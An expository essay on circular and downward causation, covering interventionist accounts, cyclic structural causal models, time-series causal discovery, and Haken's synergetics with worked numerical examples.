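# Circular and Downward Causation in Nonlinear Hierarchical Systems

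## Causal chains, causal loops and levels

Circular causation is causation in which a variable influences others that also influence it. For example, when prey is scarce, predators starve, and the prey then recovers because there are fewer predators. Downward causation, a related but more disputed idea, is the claimed influence of a whole, or of one of its properties, on its parts. Someone who says that a crowd's panic made one of its members run is claiming downward causation. Both ideas arise in hierarchical systems, where parts form wholes that are themselves parts of larger wholes.

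Cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines that Norbert Wiener set out in 1948, dealt mainly with loops. Synergetics, which the physicist Hermann Haken developed from the 1970s, dealt with collective patterns and the parts that produce them. Brain researchers drew on both. Liljenström (2025), in *Circular causality in volition*, repeats a worry dating back to cybernetics that cause and effect become hard to tell apart when a system's output influences its input. The difficulty depends a good deal on what one means by a cause.

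### Causes and interventions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* surveys an account of causation in which X causes Y if an intervention on X would change Y. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. For example, a low barometer reading predicts a storm because low atmospheric pressure produces both, but the reading doesn't cause the storm, since turning the needle by hand doesn't change the weather.

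The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave this idea a mathematical form. He describes a system by a structural causal model, a set of equations in which each variable has its own equation showing how it depends on its direct causes. To intervene on X, one replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves the other equations unchanged. Pearl writes this intervention as do(X = x). In the barometer case, P(storm | reading = low) is higher than P(storm), but P(storm | do(reading = low)) equals P(storm).

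Observation alone often cannot settle which equations are right. Suppose that Y = aX + U and Z = bX + cY + V, where U and V stand for unmeasured influences. Substituting the first equation into the second gives Z = dX + W, with d = b + ac and W = cU + V. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example to show that the original and rewritten systems imply the same correlations among X, Y and Z. They differ only when someone intervenes on Y, which changes Z in the original system but not in the rewritten one.

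The philosophers James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock spelled out what a clean intervention on X requires if one wants to learn whether X causes Y:

- The intervention alone determines X.
- It does not reach Y by a route that bypasses X. (A pill that helps only because patients expect it to help fails here.)
- Nothing that caused the intervention also affects Y by another route.
- Other causes of Y keep their values, except those that lie on the path from the intervention through X to Y.

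Dijkstra and de Bruin (2016), in *Cognitive Neuroscience and Causal Inference*, quote Woodward's definition of a direct cause, which builds on such interventions. X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a chosen set of variables, if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y or its probability while all the other variables in the set keep their values. The definition can't explain causation to someone who has no causal notions, since "intervention" is itself a causal notion. But it can be applied in a laboratory, and it allows causal loops, because testing whether X causes Y and testing whether Y causes X are separate experiments that can both give a positive result.

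### Levels and supervenience

A level is a scale of description at which one divides a system into parts. A neuroscientist can describe a piece of cortex neuron by neuron or population by population. If one neuron in a population of a hundred speeds up by five spikes a second and another slows down by five, the population's average firing rate stays the same. But the average cannot change unless at least one neuron's firing rate changes. Philosophers call this relation supervenience, meaning that the higher-level state cannot differ unless the lower-level state does.

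Dijkstra and de Bruin, who apply supervenience to mental states and brain states, add that it is not itself a causal relation. The average is a fact about the hundred neurons, not an effect of them. The intervention test requires keeping the other causes of the outcome fixed. If the neurons also affect the outcome, this is impossible, because nobody can change the average without changing at least one neuron. Whether to relax the requirement for wholes and parts is one of the main disputes about downward causation.

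### Two meanings of "linear"

Writers on this subject usually contrast circular causation with "linear" causation, a term that causes a lot of confusion. Lancaster University's glossary entry *Circular (or non-linear) causality* treats "circular" and "non-linear" as synonyms in its title. Alexander Hölken's *Mechanistic Explanations in the Cognitive Sciences* (2024) incorrectly calls acyclic causal graphs (diagrams whose arrows never lead back to their starting point) linear "in the mathematical sense", partly because they leave out feedback.

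In mathematics, a relation is linear if the effects of separate inputs add up: f(x₁ + x₂) = f(x₁) + f(x₂), and doubling the input doubles the output. If Y = aX + U, then raising X by one unit raises Y by a, whatever the value of U. In a nonlinear system, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the change in Y can depend on Y's other causes, so the effect of X has a definite size only for given values of those other causes. Linear causation is a different concept, meaning causation that runs along a chain from earlier causes to later effects without returning.

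A system can be nonlinear without being circular, and circular without being nonlinear. An example of the first is a row of switches, each feeding the next, that output 1 if their input is at least 1 and 0 otherwise. An input of 0.6 to the first switch does nothing on its own, but two such inputs at once total 1.2 and turn on the whole row. The system is nonlinear because the combined effect is not the sum of the separate effects, but it is still a causal chain because no switch affects an earlier one.

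A linear system can be a causal loop, as when two variables, x and y, each become half of the other's previous value at every step. If x starts at 8 and y at 0, then y is 4 after one step, x is 2 after two, and y is 1 after three. Starting x at 16 instead doubles every number in the series, because the system is linear. It is a loop because a quarter of any disturbance to x returns to x two steps later. Interventions confirm that each variable affects the other, since y settles at 4 when x is held at 8, and x settles at 4 when y is held at 8.

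Brains combine thresholds with feedback, which is probably why people who study them so often conflate the two. The distinction affects what one can conclude from a finding. If two stimuli together produce a larger response than the sum of their separate effects, that is evidence of nonlinearity but not of loops. The same is true of some of the arguments in The Transmitter's *Beyond Newtonian causation in neuroscience*, a discussion among three researchers. In it, the neuroscientist Peter Ulric Tse objects to the billiard-ball picture of neurons because a neuron fires only when its inputs meet certain criteria, such as arriving together. He is right about neurons, but such a cell can be part of a one-way chain, like any other threshold switch. Tse raises feedback as a further point.

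### Hölken's three assumptions

Hölken's target is mechanistic explanation, which accounts for what a system does by dividing it into components and finding what each contributes. In his example of a lamp, someone flips the switch, which closes the circuit, and current reaches the bulb and lights it. These steps are relations at one scale, where the output of one component is the input of the next. Other relations hold between scales. If a solar cell powers the lamp, the absorption of photons inside the cell is part of the power source's working, not a cause of it.

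Explaining the lamp requires knowing only how its components connect and what state each is in. Every component is a module, meaning that its response depends only on its input and internal state. An experimenter can therefore vary the inputs to one component at a time and combine the results. Hölken argues that this procedure depends on three assumptions.

- Structural fixation: the connections between components, and the range of states open to each, stay the same over the period that the explanation covers.
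- Temporal linearity: an effect cannot influence the cause that preceded it.
- Scale specificity: processes at different scales do not act on each other causally. Smaller ones make up larger ones.

A thermostat works differently from the lamp. When the room cools, the thermostat turns the heater on; the room then warms and the thermostat turns the heater off. Holding the sensor at 15 degrees keeps the heater on, and forcing the heater on raises the sensor reading, so each causes the other by the intervention test. This is negative feedback, which reduces deviations from some value. Positive feedback amplifies them, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker. The thermostat's wiring never changes and its components are all of roughly one scale, so the first and third assumptions hold, but the second fails, though only on one reading.

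Hölken's wording joins two claims. The first, that nothing affects its own past, is true of the thermostat. The temperature at noon affects the heater a minute later, and the heater affects the temperature at ten past. The second, that influence never returns to the variable where it started, is false of the thermostat. A loop among variables is therefore still a chain among dated events. But to explain why the room reaches and stays near 20 degrees from almost any starting point, one has to see that the same two dependences recur. A chain written out for a whole winter would explain this poorly, even if every link were correct.

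A loop violates the first assumption when activity alters the connections that carry it. In learning, for example, the firing of neurons changes synapses, which then alter later firing. A loop between a whole and its parts, if such loops exist, violates the third assumption. Hölken thinks that biological systems commonly violate both assumptions and offers two main cases.

The superior colliculus is a brain structure that directs eye movements, and each neuron in its deep layer responds most strongly to targets at one location. Lee, Rohrer and Sparks (1988) chemically silenced neurons at one site in monkeys. The monkeys could still look at the silenced neurons' preferred location, but when the target was nearby, their gaze landed too far from that location. Hölken concludes that the pattern of activity across the population encodes a target's position, and that single neurons are not modules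 with a narrow function.

The first half of that seems right, but the experiment does not reveal a loop. Suppose the eyes simply move to the average of the neurons' preferred positions, weighted by activity, and a target at 10 degrees drives neurons that prefer 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 degrees with strengths 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1. The average is 10. Silencing the neuron at 10 leaves the average at 10, while silencing the one at 8 instead moves it to 10.25, away from the silenced site. A fixed, one-way calculation therefore produces both results, so they are consistent with all three assumptions. Hölken has better evidence against structural fixation in work by Yu, Stein and Rowland (2009), in which repeated exposure to stimuli from more than one sense changed how collicular neurons respond.

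His other case is a wolf population that starts hunting in packs when prey becomes rare. Hölken argues that individual wolves together make up the pack's strategy, and that the strategy in turn affects what each wolf does, through scattered events that look unconnected to the individual wolf. A sceptic will answer that each of those events is one wolf affecting another. The case would then be a loop at one level and would not refute the third assumption. The example alone does not show which description is right.

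Researchers also disagree about how much scientists rely on causal chains. In The Transmitter, the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell writes that the habit of treating neurons as links in a chain, each driving the next, goes back to early studies of reflexes. The philosopher Aliya Rumana, replying to him, thinks he overestimates the problem. In her view, finding which neurons trigger a behaviour is a first step, after which researchers ask what about the circuit gives those neurons their effect.

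### Freeman on where linear causes come from

The neuroscientist Walter Freeman went further in *Consciousness, Intentionality, and Causality* (1999). He argued that linear causation cannot explain brains, which are material systems with distributed nonlinear feedback, and that brains work by "circular causality without agency". He thought causal chains seem natural to people because of how they experience their own actions. When a person acts, signals from the act itself reach awareness, and the person perceives the act as a cause. The consequences arrive through the senses, and the person perceives them as an effect. People then apply this pattern to objects and events to predict and control them and to hold one another responsible. Freeman called this habit the bedrock of technology and social contracts.

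The contrast between linear and circular causation is older than Freeman. *Not in the drug, not in the brain*, an article on psychedelic experience, finds it in Maurice Merleau-Ponty's *The Structure of Behavior*. Others besides Freeman have also tied the idea of a cause to the experience of acting. The philosophers Peter Menzies and Huw Price (1993) tried to define causation this way, proposing that A causes B just in case bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why this fails. An experimenter could read the atmospheric pressure and freely choose to set a barometer needle to match, and the needle would still predict storms without causing them. There were also causes in the very early universe, when no agent could have existed.

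The conditions on interventions were designed to correct these faults, and they do not refer to agents. Freeman may well be right about how people acquire the idea of a cause, but the idea they now use in experiments no longer depends on agency, and it applies readily to the heater and the thermostat. His claim about brains is more defensible if "linear" means "chain-like", because the feedback rules out a one-way causal account. The nonlinearity, which he mentions alongside the feedback, is a separate obstacle.

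### Loops within a level and loops between levels

Freeman's circle also differs in kind from the thermostat's. In Lancaster University's summary, a large-scale brain state such as attention influences individual neurons while those neurons create and sustain it. The same entry gives the thermostat as an example of circular causality, as if the two cases differed only in complexity.

Fuchs (2020), in *The Circularity of the Embodied Mind*, distinguishes feedback cycles from "circular causality", a term he reserves for the relation between an organism and its own parts. In the feedback cycle he describes, the brain regulates the organs through nerves and hormones, and signals about heart rate, blood pressure and glucose return to the brain. His terminology is not standard, but the distinction matters. The brain and heart are separate, so a surgeon can pace the heart and watch the brain, or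 stimulate a nerve and watch the heart, and each influence takes time to arrive. A population's average firing rate, by contrast, is not separate from the neurons and does not lag behind them.

Evidence for one kind of loop is therefore not evidence for the other. In the cortical model that Liljenström describes, excitatory nodes stimulate inhibitory ones, which act back on them, and all the nodes stand for populations of cells at one level. His further conclusion that mental and neural processes influence each other needs a separate argument, at least if mental states supervene on neural ones. Haken's synergetics raises the same issue more exactly, because its equations represent the whole as an order parameter, a quantity that summarises the collective pattern of many parts. Haken wrote that order parameters determine the behaviour of the parts and that the parts determine the order parameters.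 A commentary on *Not in the drug, not in the brain* objects to treating all such reciprocal relations as the same. It argues that parts and wholes may constitute each other, and that this differs from circular causation.

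## Feedback loops at one level and how causal models represent them

The thermostat is a loop among variables but a chain among dated events. Some researchers conclude that loops are just a side effect of leaving out the dates. Suppose that two variables influence each other:

x = 0.5y + u

y = 0.8x + v

The terms u and v stand for outside influences. If both equations hold at the same instant, each variable seems to help produce itself. If we index the variables by time, the first equation becomes x(t+1) = 0.5y(t) + u and the second becomes y(t+1) = 0.8x(t) + v. Then x affects y at the next step, and y affects x at the step after that. A diagram with a separate node for each variable at each time step contains no cycles. Modellers call drawing the system this way unrolling the loop.

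Kalinin (2026), in *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs*, argues that in physical systems where influences take time to travel, a cycle among variables at one instant is an artefact of leaving time out of the model. Bongers, Forré and colleagues (2021), who provide much of the mathematics of cyclic models in *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables*, also accept that the underlying processes have no cycles over time. They say cycles arise when a model approximates such a process or describes only its equilibrium, the state in which it stops changing.

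Unrolling does settle the worry that feedback would require an event to cause itself. Most philosophers think self-causation is impossible, and those who take it seriously usually discuss time travel. *Causal Loops and Direct Self-Causation*, for example, considers a pool ball that falls into a wormhole, emerges earlier and knocks its younger self in. The philosopher David Lewis allowed that an event in such a loop could cause itself through other events, but never directly. The article replies that the loop as a whole would cause itself directly. Neither position matters for a heater and a thermometer, because no event in ordinary feedback affects its own past.

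But unrolling doesn't reveal a first cause, because there is always an earlier x and an earlier y. The early events also don't explain where the system ends up. With u = 1, v = 0 and both variables starting at 0, x takes the values 0, 1, 1, 1.4, 1.4, 1.56, approaching 1.67, while y approaches 1.33. Starting both at 10 gives the same limits. The endpoint depends on the product 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, which is the fraction of a disturbance to x that returns to x after one trip round the loop. When v = 0, x approaches u/(1 − 0.4), a result that can only be derived from both equations together.

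Kalinin himself accepts cyclic models as legitimate descriptions of equilibria, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Cyclic models are also useful when measurements are too infrequent to unroll a loop over time, as when an economist has only yearly prices for a loop that runs every week.

### Interventions on a loop

A cyclic causal model is a structural causal model in which some variables cause each other, directly or indirectly. Pearl's rule for interventions still applies. For example, in a model where x = 0.5y + u and y also depends on x, setting y to 0 replaces the equation for y but leaves the equation for x unchanged. When u = 1, the intervention lowers x from 1.67 to 1, and the difference of 0.67 is due to the feedback through y.

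Setting x works the same way. As *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) points out, fixing one variable breaks the return path from the other, so the fixed variable has the same effect as in a one-way model with the same equation for the other variable. Raising the fixed value of x by one unit therefore raises y by 0.8.

Observational data give a different number. Suppose u and v vary independently and equally widely across many copies of the system, and someone records x and y after each copy has settled. The best-fitting line for predicting y from x then has a slope of 1.04, because some of the association comes from y's effect on x. The line for predicting x from y has a slope of 0.79, although the causal coefficient is 0.5. Collecting more data of the same kind wouldn't remove these gaps between the slopes and the causal coefficients.

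An experimenter can also add a constant 1 to the equation for x and leave the loop intact. Then x rises by 1.67 and y by 1.33. The question of how much y changes when someone adds one unit to x therefore has two correct answers, 0.8 if the experimenter holds x at its new value and 1.33 if the loop stays intact.

### Solutions that the system never reaches

If one changes 0.5 to 2, the equations still have exactly one solution, x = −1.67 and y = −1.33, but repeated updating from zero gives x = 0, 1, 1, 2.6, 2.6, 5.16 and then ever larger values. Each trip around the loop now multiplies a disturbance to x by 1.6, so the system moves further and further from its equilibrium unless it starts exactly there. The solution also misleads about interventions, because raising u lowers the x that solves the equations but pushes the actual x up.

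Whether a system settles can depend on facts that the equations leave out. Take x = −2y + 1 and y = 0.8x, whose solution is x = 0.38 and y = 0.31. If both variables jump at each step to the values that the equations give, they overshoot in alternating directions by growing amounts. If each moves only a tenth of the way at each step, they settle. (Slower adjustment doesn't rescue the previous example, because there the error grows in one direction.)

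*From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models* (Mooij, Janzing and Schölkopf, 2013) starts with differential equations, which give each variable's rate of change, and derives the causal model from their equilibrium. It doesn't treat structural equations as update rules.

Their main example is a row of masses connected by springs. Suppose that two equal masses lie between walls at positions 0 and 3, and that three identical springs link the first wall, the two masses and the second wall. Friction eventually brings the masses to rest. At that point the forces on each mass cancel, which puts each one halfway between its neighbours:

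q₁ = q₂/2

q₂ = (q₁ + 3)/2

The masses rest at 1 and 2. Holding the second at 2.4 brings the first to rest at 1.2, and holding the first at 0.4 brings the second to rest at 1.7. Each position is therefore a cause of the other under the intervention test, and the equations correctly predict both results.

The general method is to write the rate of change of every variable, set all the rates to zero, and solve each resulting equation for the variable whose rate it came from, treating the others as fixed. Each equation must stay matched to its variable, since an intervention on q₁ replaces only the equation for q₁. The system must also be stable, meaning that it reaches the same equilibrium from any starting point, both on its own and under the relevant interventions. The method discards how fast the system approaches equilibrium, so masses in air and masses in oil have the same causal model,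 though those in air may swing for a minute and those in oil hardly at all.

Predators and prey, the first example of circular causation here, fail the stability requirement in the standard Lotka–Volterra model. The model has an equilibrium at which both species coexist, but the populations cycle around it forever. Mooij and colleagues also consider an intervention that holds the number of wolves constant. They conclude that the rabbits then die out for nearly every number of wolves, but in these equations the rabbits die out only if the number of wolves is above a threshold, and below it they multiply without limit. Either way, a table of equilibrium values would not describe the cycle that made the example interesting.

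### What an equilibrium can hide

Even when a feedback loop settles, its equilibrium values may not show that one variable affects another. Blom, van Diepen and Mooij (2020), in *Conditional independences and causal relations implied by sets of equations*, analyse a bathtub with the tap running and the drain open. The water rises until its pressure drives water out as fast as the tap lets it in. Widening the drain increases the outflow at first, but the water level then falls until the outflow returns to its old value. Among tubs that have settled, drain size is therefore unrelated to outflow, even though the water flows out through the drain.

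Blom and colleagues show that a standard algorithm for learning causal diagrams from data, applied to such a system, produces a diagram with no straightforward causal interpretation. The algorithm relies on conditional independence. In a chain from a to b to c, for example, knowing a doesn't help predict c once b is known. In models without cycles, researchers can read such independences off the diagram using a rule called d-separation. Bongers and colleagues explain that this rule can fail in nonlinear loops, where researchers need σ-separation, a rule that implies fewer independences. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* notes that even with the right rule, some different feedback structures imply the same independences.

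Two variables can depend on each other without feedback. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates pressure, volume and temperature at equilibrium. At a fixed temperature, someone can set the volume by moving a piston, which determines the pressure, or set the pressure by loading the piston with a weight, which determines the volume. Kalinin calls such a relation a "causal zero" because it has no direction until someone specifies which variable is controlled and which responds. Drawing arrows in both directions between pressure and volume would wrongly suggest two mechanisms like those of the heater and thermometer.

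### Unique solvability and simple models

An acyclic model always has exactly one solution for given outside influences, because one can compute the variables in order. A cyclic model may have many solutions or none. Bongers and colleagues give two simple examples. The equations x = y and y = x have infinitely many solutions, since any number works for both variables, while x = y + 1 and y = x have no solution.

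An intervention can also destroy a solution, as Bongers, Peters and colleagues (2016) show in *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models*. Without the random influences in their example, the equations are:

x₁ = x₂

x₂ = x₁ + x₃

x₃ = −x₁

The only solution is 0 for all three. x₁ and x₂ reinforce each other, and x₃ acts as a brake. Intervening to set x₃ to 1 removes the brake, and the first two equations become x₁ = x₂ and x₂ = x₁ + 1, which contradict each other. A further intervention that sets x₂ to 1 restores a solution, with x₁ = 1. In a physical system whose variables adjust gradually, the contradiction corresponds to x₁ and x₂ rising forever once x₃ is fixed at 1, whereas all three variables settle if x₃ can respond.

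The 2021 paper excludes such cases by defining a class of "simple" models. A model is simple if, for any subset of its variables, holding the others at any values leaves exactly one solution for that subset. (The definition ignores values of the outside influences that have zero probability.) All acyclic models are simple, and so are many cyclic ones. A simple model gives definite probabilities for observations and interventions, and it remains simple after an intervention. One can also drop variables from it without changing its predictions about the rest.

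Simplicity doesn't guarantee stability, though. The pair x = 2y + 1 and y = 0.8x passes the test, because it has one solution as a whole and one for each variable when the other is fixed. But if the values start away from the joint solution, repeated updating moves them further from it. A modeller who has proved that the equations have a unique solution still has to show that the real system reaches it.

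### Loops with more than one stable state

A linear loop has one solution, none or infinitely many, while a nonlinear loop can have several separate solutions. For example, the loop x = tanh(2y) and y = tanh(2x) has three, in which x and y are both 0, both about 0.96 or both about −0.96. Here tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1 and is steepest at 0.

The solution at 0 is unstable. If x and y both start at 0.1, updating takes them to 0.20, 0.38, 0.64, 0.85 and 0.94, and they settle at 0.96. If they start at −0.1, they settle at −0.96. Near 0 the loop amplifies any deviation, while near the two outer solutions the S-curve is almost flat, so deviations shrink.

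The system therefore has a memory. Suppose both variables have settled at 0.96 and an experimenter holds y at −1 until x falls to −0.96. When the experimenter releases y, both variables stay near −0.96. A milder intervention that holds y at 0.2 lowers x to 0.38, but both variables return to 0.96 afterwards. Someone who knows both equations still needs the system's history or a measurement to tell which state it is in.

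Unrolling describes each of these histories correctly and shows why the past matters much more here than in the linear loop, where the starting point made no difference in the end. But the two equations together produce the two lasting states and allow a large enough push to move the system from one to the other. Cutting either connection leaves only one resting state.

The model isn't simple in Bongers and colleagues' sense, although holding either variable fixed gives the other a unique value. *Equilibrium Causal Games* (2026) adds the missing information by making an equilibrium-selection rule part of the definition of a cyclic model. For the tanh pair, such a rule would have to reflect the system's history, which the two equations don't contain. Kalinin instead keeps the differential equations and defines interventions relative to an attractor, a state or pattern of motion towards which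 the system tends. This approach also covers systems that cycle forever, but it requires knowing the dynamics.

A related problem arises in some biochemical reaction networks, where the starting concentrations affect the equilibrium. Blom and colleagues note that standard structural causal models can't represent these systems, which need extra equations to describe how the equilibrium depends on the initial conditions.

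### Counterfactuals in loops

A counterfactual question is about what would have happened in a particular case. Suppose someone observes x = 2 and y = 2 in the original linear loop. The equations then imply that u = 1 and v = 0.4. If y had been 0, x would have been 1.

A twin model formalizes this calculation using two copies of the equations with the same values of u and v. One copy matches what happened, and the other includes the intervention. In a loop, the intervened copy may have no solution or more than one, in which case the question has no definite answer.

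*Cyclic Counterfactuals under Shift-Scale Interventions* (Saha, Rathore and Garain, 2025) gives conditions that rule this out. It studies interventions that multiply a variable's equation by a number a and add a number b, so that the variable still responds to its causes. For example, a person might take 20% more of a drug than they otherwise would. Setting a to 0 gives Pearl's ordinary intervention. In the case described above, halving x's response changes its equation to x = 0.25y + 0.5, and the solution is x = 0.75 and y = 1.

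Their main condition is that the equations form a contraction, meaning that applying them to any two states brings the states closer together by at least some fixed proportion. A contraction has exactly one solution, and updating always leads to it. Saha and colleagues prove that every contraction is a simple model, and that the counterfactuals remain well defined as long as a lies between −1 and 1. Larger values can leave the equations with no solution. For example, multiplying x's equation by 2.5 gives x = 1.25y + 2.5, and substituting y = 0.8x + 0.4 gives x = x + 3.

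The theorem is sound, but it excludes much of the interesting behavior of feedback systems. A contraction can't have two stable states, so the condition rules out every switch and every tanh-type memory. In those systems, the effect of an intervention depends on its timing and duration, which a model without time can't represent.

In *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, Beretta (2026) describes structural causal models as compressed representations of processes that unfold over time. The thesis maps stable vector autoregressive models, in which each variable is a weighted sum of earlier values plus noise, to causal models of their equilibria. The autoregressive models can also answer questions about the period before the system settles, which may be the only period that matters to a patient or a central bank.

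### Looking for loops in time series

Researchers often cannot intervene and have only records of two variables over time. The economist Clive Granger proposed the best-known test for such data in 1969. X "Granger-causes" Y if past values of X improve predictions of Y that already use Y's own past and any other available information. Researchers can run the test in both directions, so in principle it can detect a loop.

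The test can fail when the system is deterministic. In the linear loop, y(t+1) = 0.8x(t) + v and x(t) = 0.5y(t−1) + u, so y(t+1) = 0.4y(t−1) + 0.8u + v. If u and v are constant, the past of y predicts its future perfectly. Adding x can't improve the prediction, so the test detects no influence of x on y, even though setting x would change y. If u varies randomly from step to step, x(t) contains information about y(t+1) that the past of y doesn't, and the test works again.

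A noiseless linear loop soon settles and leaves nothing to predict, but chaotic systems keep fluctuating without noise, so the problem persists for them. Floris Takens proved in 1981 that, under fairly general conditions, enough past values of one variable identify the state of the whole deterministic system. Granger's test requires X to contain information that Y's history lacks, but Y's history then already contains that information.

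George Sugihara and colleagues turned this difficulty into a method in *Detecting Causality in Complex Ecosystems* (2012). They reasoned that if X drives Y, Y's history contains information about X, so one should be able to reconstruct X from Y. Suppose x changes by its own rule and y(t+1) = g(y(t)) + cx(t). Anyone who knows g and c can recover x(t) as (y(t+1) − g(y(t)))/c. No similar formula recovers y from x, because y does not affect x.

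Their method, convergent cross mapping, tests whether X drives Y without knowing the equations. For each moment, it takes the last few values of Y and searches the record for other moments when Y had a similar recent history. It then estimates the present X by averaging X at those moments, giving closer matches more weight. The estimates are correlated with the true values, and the procedure is repeated with longer records. If X drives Y, longer records contain closer matches, so the correlation should rise and level off. Success in estimating X from Y is evidence that X affects Y, not that Y affects X.

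Sugihara and colleagues tested the method on simulated species whose populations rose and fell together for a while and later moved in opposite directions, so a simple correlation was useless. In laboratory records of a microscopic predator and its prey, they found that each species influenced the other. For Pacific sardines and anchovies, whose catches have tended to alternate, they found evidence that sea temperature affected both species but no sign that either affected the other.

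Like Granger's test, the method needs variation, so it can't detect a loop resting at equilibrium. Noise and short records make the matches poor. Shared rhythms are a more serious problem because they produce false positives. Sarah Cobey and Edward Baskerville (2016) simulated two disease strains and found that the original method detected interactions between independent strains that merely oscillated at similar frequencies. Stricter criteria removed that error, but the method remained sensitive to high levels of noise in the dynamics.

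Strong coupling can also make a one-way influence look like a loop. If X drives Y so forcefully that Y's state becomes a function of X's, one can estimate each from the other. Sugihara and colleagues recognised this limitation. An experimenter could distinguish a one-way influence from a loop by holding Y fixed and checking whether X changes.

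## How a collective pattern and its parts determine each other

If one variable follows another closely enough, anyone who knows the second can calculate the first. This makes causes hard to find in time series, but it also means that a few variables can sometimes describe a system with millions. Hermann Haken built synergetics on that possibility. He studied systems whose parts form patterns without anyone arranging them, and he claimed that in such systems the pattern and the parts determine each other.

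Haken (2017), in *What Can Synergetics Contribute to Embodied Aesthetics?*, uses a concert audience to explain his terms. At first people clap irregularly. As they get more excited, a few happen to clap in rhythm, and soon the whole hall joins in. The audience's excitement is the control parameter, a quantity from outside the pattern that determines whether one can form. Beyond a critical level of excitement, the irregular clapping becomes unstable, so a chance rhythm spreads instead of dying away. The common rhythm is the order parameter, which Haken says both describes the state of the whole and prescribes what each part does. He calls the second role "enslavement". Because the clappers together produce the rhythm that enslaves them, he calls this circular causality.

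Describing and prescribing are very different jobs. A description of the applause doesn't make anyone clap, whereas the sound of it might.

Haken's favourite example was the laser. Schweitzer, Andres and colleagues (2025), in *Active matter synchronization and synergetics*, describe how it works in three steps. Energy flows in above a critical rate, the parts interact to produce an order parameter, and the order parameter feeds back on the parts. In a gas laser, the parts are atoms between two mirrors. When the energy supply is weak, each atom emits a short train of light waves independently of the others. Above the critical rate, a single light wave, the order parameter, dominates and stimulates the atoms to emit in step with it.

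The feedback here is a physical process. An experimenter can shine in light from a second laser and see how the atoms respond, or cover a mirror and watch the wave disappear. But the light wave isn't made of atoms, so if the atoms are the parts, Haken's main example is a loop between two different things, like the heater and the thermometer, rather than a whole acting on its own parts.

The word "parameter" can also be confusing. Bick, Goodfellow and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the dynamics of biological and neural oscillator networks*, warn that an order parameter is something one observes, unlike the parameters a modeller sets. Liljenström uses "order parameter" for a quantity Q that represents neuromodulator levels or motivation in his cortical model. Q is an input to the model's dynamics, so it would be a control parameter under Haken's definitions.

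### The slaving principle

Two equations are enough to show what "enslavement" means mathematically:

du/dt = λu − us

ds/dt = −γs + u²

Here u is the order parameter and λ the control parameter. If λ is positive and s is zero, u grows exponentially. The variable s decays at the rate γ, but u² drives it up, and s in turn slows the growth of u.

Suppose that γ is large. Then s quickly reaches the value at which its own rate of change is zero, which is s = u²/γ, and it stays close to that value while u slowly changes. Substituting this into the first equation gives

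du/dt = λu − u³/γ

which contains only u. With λ = 0.1 and γ = 10, u grows from any small positive value until u² = λγ = 1. It therefore settles at 1, or at −1 if it starts out negative, and s settles at 0.1. If λ is negative, u and s both die away.

Kuramoto and Nakao (2019), in *On the Concept of Dynamical Reduction*, call this step adiabatic elimination, and explain that Haken called it the slaving principle because slow modes "slave" fast ones. A mode is a pattern of activity across the system whose strength can be described by a single number. The method works when the two time scales are far apart. In the example, u takes about 1/λ = 10 time units to change appreciably, and s takes about 1/γ = 0.1. Near a threshold, the time scales are always far apart because λ passes through zero there, making u arbitrarily slow. This is why Haken's results concern systems close to an instability.

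The approximation can fail elsewhere. If γ is 0.1 instead of 10, both variables are equally slow. The single equation then predicts that u rises smoothly to 0.1, but in the full system u overshoots 0.1 and oscillates around it before settling. In this system, such oscillations occur near the resting state whenever γ is less than 8λ.

The approximation also fails briefly after someone disturbs s. Suppose u rests at 1 and an experimenter raises s suddenly from 0.1 to 1. Within half a time unit s has almost returned to 0.1, but u has fallen by about 8% and takes many times longer to recover. So the "enslaved" variable affects the order parameter. Holding s at 0 makes u grow without limit, while holding it at 0.2 makes u die out. Holding u at 2 brings s to 0.4. By the intervention test, each variable is a cause of the other, and u stops growing only because of s. "Enslavement" is a bad name for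 this relationship because it means only that s adjusts faster than u.

The loop between u and s is causal, because they are separate variables and we can set either one and let the other respond.

### Coupled oscillators

The physicist Yoshiki Kuramoto's model of synchronisation, from 1975, looks like another example of the same thing. It represents fireflies, heart cells or neurons as N oscillators. Each has a phase θᵢ, an angle that gives its position in its cycle, and a natural frequency ωᵢ at which it would run alone. As Ott and Antonsen (2008), in *Low Dimensional Behavior of Large Systems of Globally Coupled Oscillators*, write it, the model is

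dθᵢ/dt = ωᵢ + (K/N) Σⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ)

where K is the strength of the coupling. An oscillator speeds up in response to others that are less than half a cycle ahead of it and slows down in response to those less than half a cycle behind.

To define the order parameter r, mark every phase as a point on a circle of radius 1 and take the average position of the points. The distance of this average from the centre is r, and its direction is the average phase ψ:

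r·exp(iψ) = (1/N) Σⱼ exp(iθⱼ)

If all the phases are equal, r is 1. If the oscillators are spread evenly round the circle, r is 0. Two oscillators a quarter of a cycle apart give r = 0.71.

Now multiply both sides by exp(−iθᵢ) and keep the imaginary parts. The right-hand side becomes the average of sin(θⱼ − θᵢ), which is what appears in the model, and the left-hand side becomes r sin(ψ − θᵢ). Each oscillator's equation is therefore

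dθᵢ/dt = ωᵢ + Kr sin(ψ − θᵢ)

One can check this with the two oscillators at 0 and 90 degrees. In the original equation, the first oscillator's coupling term is (K/2)(sin 0° + sin 90°) = K/2. In the new one, r is 0.71 and ψ is 45 degrees, so the term is K × 0.71 × sin 45°, which is also K/2.

Whether the oscillators synchronise depends on how much their natural frequencies differ. The standard calculation assumes a Lorentzian distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails, in which half the oscillators lie within a distance Δ of the central frequency. (Δ is the half-width of the curve at half its height.) For very many oscillators, r then falls to 0 if K is below K_c = 2Δ, and above this threshold it settles at

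r = √(1 − K_c/K)

With Δ = 0.5 and K = 2, the threshold is 1 and r is about 0.71. An oscillator can keep pace with the common rhythm if its natural frequency is within Kr = 1.41 of the centre. About 78% of the oscillators are in this range, and the rest drift.

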